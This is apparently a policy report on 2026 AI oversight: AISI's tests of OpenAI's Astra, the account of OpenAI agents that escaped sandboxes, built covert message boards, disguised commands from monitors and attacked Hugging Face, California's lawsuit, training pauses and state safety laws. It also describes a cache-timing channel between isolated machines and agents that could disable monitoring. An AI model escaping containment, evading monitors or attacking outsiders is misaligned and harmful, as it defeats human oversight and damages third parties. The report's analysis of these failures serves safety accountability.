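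An important weakness of AISI's result is that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacked outsiders only when it had correctly concluded that they weren't real, the test would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But models from another developer had earlier described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting against real targets, so a model's belief that its targets are simulated is not very reassuring. AISI was running further experiments on this. The difficulty comes partly from using simulated people to make the test safe, since July's test gave stronger evidence about real-world behaviour only because it involved real people.

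Astra asked for permission in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, some of which it had recognised as automated. AISI also checked whether the model would sabotage AI safety research without prompting and found no instances.

OpenAI knew of the main finding before it released Astra on 3 September, because the system card published that day included it. Gooding notes that the launch announcement, which far more people would read, left it out. OpenAI still deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result at launch when it could have waited for AISI to do so. The finding does not appear to have changed the release decision. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but the reasons OpenAI gives for its strongest safeguards are the model's capabilities and its own experience of using Astra internally, not AISI's test.

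### How much a finding can do

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities. Completing a simulated attack shows that a model has the ability, but failing may mean that it lacks the ability or that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools.

The same asymmetry applies to bad behaviour. A model that misbehaves in 0.6% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of behaving well in all 500 independent runs of a test, so a clean result cannot comfortably rule that rate out. At a million runs a day, 0.6% would mean 6,000 incidents daily. Even this assumes that the test resembles ordinary use and that the model doesn't behave better when it recognises a test.

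AISI had little time to test Astra. It noted that this limited the depth of part of its analysis, and it had to leave some planned tests unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before deployment is necessary but should not be the main means of control. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. The paper favours relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring them to be reauthorised periodically. Monitoring also needs testing, and METR found weaknesses when it red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring.

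The effect of an AISI finding depends on who has to respond to it. AISI directly controls only its own tests, and its findings have had their most visible effect there. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee could have delayed Astra because of AISI's result, but nothing public shows whether its members discussed it. Transluce can take some disputes directly to that committee, while AISI has no publicly known right to do so. At Anthropic, the same finding would go to the managers who decide on releases.

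As a modest improvement, developers could promise AISI a written answer to any serious finding before release, with a copy to the directors. AISI would still have no veto, but management would have to explain why the finding did not matter before releasing the model. Developers could add this promise to the voluntary contracts that give AISI access, though they could also withdraw from it voluntarily.

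AISI can also help people put at risk by a developer's decision. After testing Mythos Preview, it urged organisations to keep software up to date, restrict access to their systems and record activity on them. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government body that helps British organisations protect themselves from cyber attacks, have published joint advice on using AI for defence. AISI does not need a developer's agreement to give such help, but it can give a specific warning about an unreleased model only if the developer has let AISI test that model.

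## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert during a test of models' hacking abilities and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, in July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. Each agent was a copy of a model working on a task by itself with software tools. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. Unlike OpenAI's staff, AISI's staff stopped every run within an hour when their security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine that July.

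OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the fullest account of what the company's staff knew and when. On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which describes how the agents behaved. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training, so readers depend mostly on OpenAI for an account of its staff's decisions.

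### What staff noticed in May and June

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, many of which have no direct internet access. The agents need software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from a server inside its research network, using a shared login. On 12 May an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some had found a way to reach the internet through the server.

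OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw an agent using this message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. This should have triggered incident escalation, the procedure for bringing a worrying observation to someone who can stop the work. OpenAI does not say what the team did next. Security teams normally look for intruders, but these agents had a valid login, and OpenAI concedes that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incident.

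The delay let the problem grow because OpenAI kept training the research model that later did most of the damage while the message board was open. OpenAI found afterwards that serious unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply during one of that model's training runs. In some cases the training had rewarded it.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for points that accept connections on a network's machines. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They also worked out that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

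The monitoring worked that day, and the responders understood much of what they had found, but the decision that followed was a mistake. OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. Some hacking is expected in a hacking test, so a port sweep may have looked like a normal part of it. But the agents were now attacking OpenAI's own server. They had gained administrator rights on it the day before, though the responders may not have known that. It is also unclear whether the responders could have stopped the run themselves or could only recommend stopping it.

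### The restart on 7 July

Late on 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package server. Responders then found an unauthorised account on it, along with plugins that let agents run commands. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' logins, and rebuilt the server without the flaw that had given the agents control. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server software, and the next day OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations.

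This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because OpenAI now knew that agents had taken over a server outside their sandboxes. Responders had identified the agents' message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders of incident response did not know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI therefore fixed a security flaw and carried on. The fix did not address the agents' habit of looking for flaws and telling one another what they found. Within about a day of the restart, agents had reached the internet by another route. On 8 July they started a new message board by writing messages in folder names.

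OpenAI does not mention its Preparedness Framework in its account of the restart. The framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level, and OpenAI does not say what level, if any, it had given the research model. OpenAI uses tests such as ExploitGym to find out what a model can do, so a model may be most dangerous during the test that would show it needs a stronger sandbox. If safeguards depend on test results, the developer needs a separate rule for the tests themselves, based on more pessimistic assumptions.

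The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) might have demanded stronger controls before the restart, though its power over internal testing is uncertain. It would first have needed to know about the crash, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told it. In the technical report, OpenAI mentions the committee only as the body that oversees the company's safety practices and reviewed the investigation and repairs. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is entitled to everything the company's directors receive, but that doesn't help much if the information hasn't reached the company's own incident leaders.

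### The attack, and a week without noticing

The new ExploitGym runs involved tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's choices about the test and the model made this more likely. ExploitGym's creators say that some of its tasks may be impossible, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also trained the research model to be highly persistent, and allowed some agents far more reasoning than it allows its customers. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandboxes and join the board.

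The two investigations differ on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI describes agents searching online for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got them. If that is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have prevented the attack.

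From 11 to 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems using flaws in the company's software and login credentials that people had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of part of its infrastructure without anyone at OpenAI noticing.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it used them mainly on coding agents that its staff worked with and did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents often reasoned openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert might not have been enough, because on 27 June staff had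 an alert and a largely correct explanation for it, and they let the run continue.

The need to test a model's full abilities explains only some of the missing protection. Testers have to turn off the filters that block hacking, because the filters would hide some of what the model can do. But a monitor that only watches doesn't have to lower the model's score, so testers can leave it on.

Monitoring also depends on reliable records. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some actions by making one command look like another, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and nobody has publicly explained the difference.

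Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had affected any of its data. On 19 July a new alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into the company's own systems. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to its own attack, which is how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible, according to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs that day and disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

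OpenAI took a week to discover the attack, which had already ended, and found it while investigating a different one. It deserves credit for telling the public within a day and for inviting outside investigators before its own inquiry was finished. But Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so the quick disclosure is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a victim hadn't noticed an attack.

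The outside investigation had its own limits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the investigators say they flagged anything important it removed. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that their worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting, though they stand by their conclusions.

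### What OpenAI changed

Under one new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. The June alert was real and the responders knew where it came from, so they should have stopped the run under this rule.

OpenAI has also extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and evaluation of frontier models. It is writing rules on which kinds of misbehaviour staff must escalate and who can pause a run or approve a restart. These rules address what went wrong in May and July, when different people each knew part of what was happening. But in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered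 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The plan leaves these decisions inside the company. OpenAI sets no severity level at which staff must inform the SSC. A requirement to tell the committee's chair whenever agents escape a sandbox would impose very little burden, and it would have involved the committee by 27 June.

### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the lawsuit in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants and allows for up to 100 others. It mainly argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

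The state makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm to everyone who relies on the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

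No court has ruled on either claim, but much of the factual account matches what OpenAI has already published. The two sides disagree mostly about how to interpret the facts.

| What California alleges | What OpenAI has said | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days | Its own timeline is similar | Very little |
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Some early signals could have led to an earlier response | Whether this broke the law |
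| The attack was foreseeable | It came from a rare and unexpected combination of events | Most of the case |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The state says this figure came from OpenAI | What counts as losing control, and how serious each case was |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively | What it handed over, and what it owed |

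OpenAI's argument that the attack was unexpected is weaker for July than for May. OpenAI blames impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. By 7 July, people at the company had seen the messages and a server takeover, and they had trained the persistence themselves. Someone who had read all the internal reports could have predicted another escape, though perhaps not an attack on Hugging Face. Apparently nobody in charge had read them all, which hardly helps the company even if it may partly excuse the individuals.

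Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists earlier cases that affected the software repository RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, and others in which agents took data from Australian government websites. The state also says that some agents reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

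Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. The state alleges that OpenAI has replied mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

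OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also said the company would continue to work with Bonta's office.

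He has a point about other developers, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also reached real organisations during tests. But his argument is about fairness and doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The independent report doesn't address that claim either, because the investigators had agreed not to examine how OpenAI responded to the warnings.

### Why the state relied on general law

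Both claims rely on California laws that apply to businesses generally. Neither is for breach of the 2025 memorandum, which Bonta negotiated himself and in which OpenAI accepted conditions on its restructuring. He had hinted at this approach when his investigation became public. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

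The memorandum probably suited Bonta's case less well than the claim that OpenAI misled the public. It mostly settles who governs OpenAI and what they may consider, so an escape from a sandbox does not automatically breach it. Its mission-only rule binds directors and members of the SSC, but the decisions of 27 June and 7 July seem to have been made by staff and managers below them. To invoke the rule, Bonta would have to show that directors took part in those decisions and weighed something other than the mission. He can support the claim of misleading the public by comparing what OpenAI said about its sandboxes with what happened in them. California courts generally ask whether such statements were likely to deceive people, so he may not need to prove what anyone at OpenAI intended.

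The memorandum also entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior OpenAI staff. If the allegation of obstruction is true, he still lacks a full list of incidents despite those meetings and a subpoena. Other states have no such agreement and must rely on general law. Pennsylvania, for example, has joined a coalition of attorneys general demanding more information about the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

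Bonta could still use the memorandum, so none of this proves that it is unenforceable. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition of community groups has asked him to evaluate whether the Foundation's governance and its compliance with the memorandum protect against conflicts of interest. The lawsuit might produce some of the evidence. The complaint's introduction refers to the Foundation and the PBC together as "OpenAI", but to hold the Foundation liable the state will probably have to show what the Foundation did or failed to do, and the SSC is the obvious place to look. Musk's lawsuit produced Kolter's testimony about delayed models, and unless the parties settle first, this one could reveal when the committee first heard about the message board.

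General law could also make OpenAI's voluntary promises partly enforceable. The state alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies while telling the public that its safeguards were strong. California's SB 53 already penalises a large developer for breaking its own frontier AI framework, but OpenAI says its framework under that law is the Frontier Governance Framework, not the fuller Preparedness Framework. If the state wins on this point, a developer could be penalised for any misleading public safety claim, whichever document contains it. The drawback is that cautious lawyers may advise developers to publish less.

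The financial penalties are hard to predict. The state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each of the two OpenAI entities would owe up to $200,000, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If it counted a million misled users separately, each entity would owe up to $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, but these may be hard to calculate for a research model that OpenAI never sold.

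An injunction would probably matter more. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test in which agents have tools, or forbid further hacking evaluations until an independent expert has approved the sandbox. Either order would cover the internal work that caused the attack, and the SSC may have no power to stop that work. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a final order could take years. Unless the judge grants a temporary order first, OpenAI will have tested many stronger models without these restrictions by then.

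## Fallback arrangements: pausing, withholding a model, assisting a rival

A court order against OpenAI could take years, so for now developers decide for themselves when to stop. Some have promised to stop under certain conditions, but in 2026 developers mostly improvised after something had gone wrong. When a company has made a promise, outsiders know what to expect and can complain if the company breaks it. An emergency decision can fit the facts better, but the company usually also decides when the emergency is over.

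### Promises made in advance

| Promise | Trigger | Who decides | When it ends | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause | A careful rival comes close to building AGI first | Not specified, presumably the company's directors | Not specified | The attorneys general, in principle |
| OpenAI's rule for "Critical" models | A model reaches that level in a tracked area | The chief executive, whom the board can overrule | OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |
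| Anthropic's pause pledge (dropped in February 2026) | Capabilities outrun safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards catch up | The board and the Trust, which received reports |

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter is the most drastic of these promises. OpenAI committed to stop competing with any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The aim was to prevent a race that left no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

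OpenAI's public benefit corporation had to adopt the Charter in the 2025 restructuring, so the clause on assisting a rival now covers the company that trains the models. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report that it still stands by the clause and describe how it has prepared to carry it out.

Carrying out the clause would be difficult. Suppose OpenAI's researchers concluded that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Someone would have to decide whether Anthropic counts as value-aligned, and OpenAI's executives have obvious reasons to find fault with it. OpenAI would then have to decide what assistance means, which could be anything from lending researchers to handing over computing power. Competition law might also limit what two leading developers can agree to. If the decision counted as a safety issue, though, OpenAI's directors could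 tell angry stockholders that the mission-only rule forbids them to consider the lost revenue.

The Preparedness Framework is more specific. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. In AI self-improvement, one sign is that AI has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and has sustained that pace for several months.

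The rule has two weaknesses. First, it requires OpenAI to specify safeguards, which a company could do quickly, although the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. Second, OpenAI had not worked out what a Critical standard would be when it wrote the rule in April 2025. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

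OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, but the minimum would still depend on how careful the rival is.

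In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3 ended this commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now relies instead on its Risk Reports and non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

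Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would help no one by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. On this view, a careful developer that pauses alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. Chris Painter of METR told the magazine that the change was understandable but a bad sign for how well the world is coping with AI's risks. He worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

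Anthropic's argument is convincing for a pause of a year or more, because a company could lose its place at the frontier in that time, but less so for a pause of a few weeks. The new condition is also hard to apply, because a company that doesn't want to pause can nearly always find a rival close enough to worry about.

### The summer pause at OpenAI

The emergency decisions of 2026 had more varied triggers.

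| Decision | Trigger | Condition for ending it | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | Over |
| OpenAI holds its largest planned RL run | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | New security requirements, and evidence from smaller runs | Restarted on 28 August |
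| OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra | Critical rating in cybersecurity | None fixed | Access to widen in stages |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet | Repairs and tests of the defences | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal alignment tests | OpenAI's "safety standards" | Withheld as of 18 November |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Apparently, incidents during its own tests | Unclear | Described as lasting several weeks |

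After OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. The public learned of the pause on 18 August, but not its exact dates.

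By then OpenAI had another reason for caution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, safety and alignment research had priority, and a significant number of Astra training runs and tests were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

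OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, so every 1,000 chips running models under supervision would need about 200 more to monitor them. An expense of that size, which continues for as long as the monitoring runs, would be harder to dismiss as a gesture than a two-week pause.

OpenAI restarted its large RL run on 28 August. Four days later it rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the larger runs were for future versions of Astra, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

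Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is disputed. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework to say which safeguards a Critical model needs, and that it was improvising measures such as isolated test environments and stronger encryption. OpenAI maintains that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough to satisfy the framework. The critics seem right that OpenAI was supposed to have the standard ready first. But OpenAI stopped a lot of work on Astra while the rating was still only a suspicion, so the rule, or at least the thinking behind it, probably had some effect.

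### Releasing a model without all its abilities

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after rating it Critical, but withheld its most advanced hacking abilities from most users. Tests showed the reason for this restriction. When experts had Astra target a well-defended browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a file.

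A small group of testers got access to these abilities first. Customers of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work, were to get access next. For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and added a monitor that can interrupt a task. When it does, ChatGPT users may have to review the action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate filters would have to catch the requests Astra didn't refuse.

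Restricting a model costs a developer much less than pausing, because the developer can still sell everything else the model does. A restriction is also easier to reverse, and OpenAI alone decides when to widen access. However, it mainly addresses misuse by customers and does less to prevent a model from attacking someone on its own initiative, as Astra did in some of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. For that risk, OpenAI depends on the model's training and the monitor.

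### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model escaped its closed training environment and reached an outside chatbot through an error in the setup of the domain name system, which matches web addresses to machines. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken a week to notice that its agents had attacked another company.

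OpenAI stopped the training and internal use of its most capable models, not just the run where the breach happened. It then had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. After July it had cut many of its research systems' internet connections but kept some for logging, measurement and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost all of those services. They also found a way to pass messages between supposedly isolated machines by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load.

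OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Its frontier models now train without live internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that OpenAI has not said what improvements would justify reconnecting them.

OpenAI's case for resuming training was fairly modest. According to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't rule out hidden routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. Given what happened after the August restart, OpenAI may well need to rely on those monitors.

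Outsiders could check only part of this. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

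The next pause should start faster, because OpenAI has built a "control room" that can halt research models' output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is built into the systems that run the models, so each research team does not need its own off switch. Someone still has to give the order, and that step failed on 27 June.

### The model OpenAI held back

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 18 November OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

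This looks like a safety test working as intended. OpenAI found a fault before release and accepted a delay that must have cost it some sales. It could probably bear the loss because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had just called its most aligned model. But outsiders don't know what score GPT-6.1 would have needed, so they couldn't tell from a later release whether the model had improved or OpenAI had lowered its standard. Withholding one model also doesn't stop work on the next. The perplexity figures OpenAI published in late November already included a GPT-6.2.

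Anthropic paused some of its training after dropping its promise to pause. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Other training presumably continued, so this was a much smaller step than the pause Anthropic had once promised.

### Who made these decisions

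The written rules had the most influence on how OpenAI handled Astra, because the Critical level determined which work had to stop. In September OpenAI went further than its rules required. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts required staff to pause only the activity behind the alert, not every other frontier run. The Indian Express reported that at the end of that month OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

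Improvised decisions can be stricter than promises, but they are easier to end early because outsiders have no agreed condition to hold the company to. The August restart illustrates the risk, since OpenAI's new requirements did not prevent another escape within a month.

Nothing public shows that the SSC, Anthropic's Trust or any investor ordered, opposed or lifted any of these pauses. The two delays the SSC formally requested came before Zico Kolter's testimony in May, so they can't be among these pauses. The committee may have been closely involved in the later decisions, but OpenAI has attributed them only to the company as a whole.

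Developers also seem to be preparing for a failure too large for a pause to fix. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, by escaped agents or a person misusing a model, that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed only that its teams discuss a range of scenarios, which it does not treat as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

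Curi describes the planning as focused mainly on educating members of Congress, who might respond by shutting down AI development. Such planning could help a company survive the aftermath, but it is not a plan for regaining control of its agents. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI gave lower priority to safety drills, preferring to test its safeguards continuously.

### Why a company hesitates to pause alone

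Kaplan's argument against pausing alone applies to every developer. Suppose companies A and B are each about to start a risky training run, and each can pause or continue. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second, in arbitrary units that combine profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A continues** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by pausing if B pauses (4 versus 3) and by continuing if B continues (2 versus 0). B faces the same choice. Both companies prefer pausing together to racing, but they may race anyway because neither trusts the other to stop. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Anthropic's condition about having a lead and OpenAI's clause about careless rivals are both ways to avoid the payoff of 0, which a company gets if it pauses while the other continues.

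How much trust A needs depends on the payoffs. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, while continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. Pausing is harder to justify with more companies. Suppose A has four rivals who decide independently, and pausing pays off only if all four pause too. Even if A is 90% sure that each rival will pause, it is only about 66% sure that all four will, which is just under the two-thirds needed.

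Verification would make A more confident that B had stopped. It would also reduce what A loses if B cheats, because A could restart as soon as it found out. If early detection raised the payoff for pausing alone from 0 to 1, A would need to be only a little more than 50% confident.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. A rival that had paused in return and relied on OpenAI's public statements would have stayed paused for 22 days while OpenAI trained.

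An assessor with access to both companies could have told the rival much sooner. METR is an obvious candidate, since it works inside Anthropic and has agreed to study OpenAI's largest RL run. The companies would have to let it disclose whether a run had stopped, which should reveal few trade secrets. It would also need records from all of a company's data centres, or the company could move the run elsewhere undetected. In October, some of the companies' negotiators suggested barring evaluators from working at two developers at once, which would make this kind of check much harder.

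Verification would not be enough if a company preferred to continue even when its rival had paused. If the 3s in the table were 5s, each company would do better by continuing whatever the other did, although both would still be better off pausing together. To pause together, they would need a contract or a law that penalised whoever continued. It's hard to know whether the 3s or the 5s are closer to reality. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have both called for a slower pace, which fits the 3s, but such statements are easy to make. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down.

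## Audits and disclosure required by law, and the voluntary White House Accord

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require developers, whoever owns them, to adopt some of the safeguards they have otherwise adopted by choice. The laws mainly require a company to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. From 2028, Illinois will also require a yearly outside audit. Six companies made similar promises in the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, which is not legally enforceable.

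| Rules | Who they cover | Outside check | Who enforces them | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | None required | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | None required | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
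| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Annual independent audit | Attorney general | January 2027, audits from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations | External model evaluations, with exceptions | European Commission; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | External auditor or evaluator | Nobody | September 2026 |

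### Three similar state laws

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three American laws very similar except for the Illinois audit requirement. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model, send state officials its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, as Cooley (2026) sets out for Illinois, so a company can't avoid these duties by changing its charter or share classes.

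The laws focus on the worst outcomes. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three laws exclude risks from information already public in a similar form, from lawful federal activity, and from combining a model with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

Even a serious incident can fall outside these definitions. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack on Hugging Face caused neither, as far as anyone knows. The attack might fit a second category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These limits may be another reason California's attorney general sued OpenAI under general business law.

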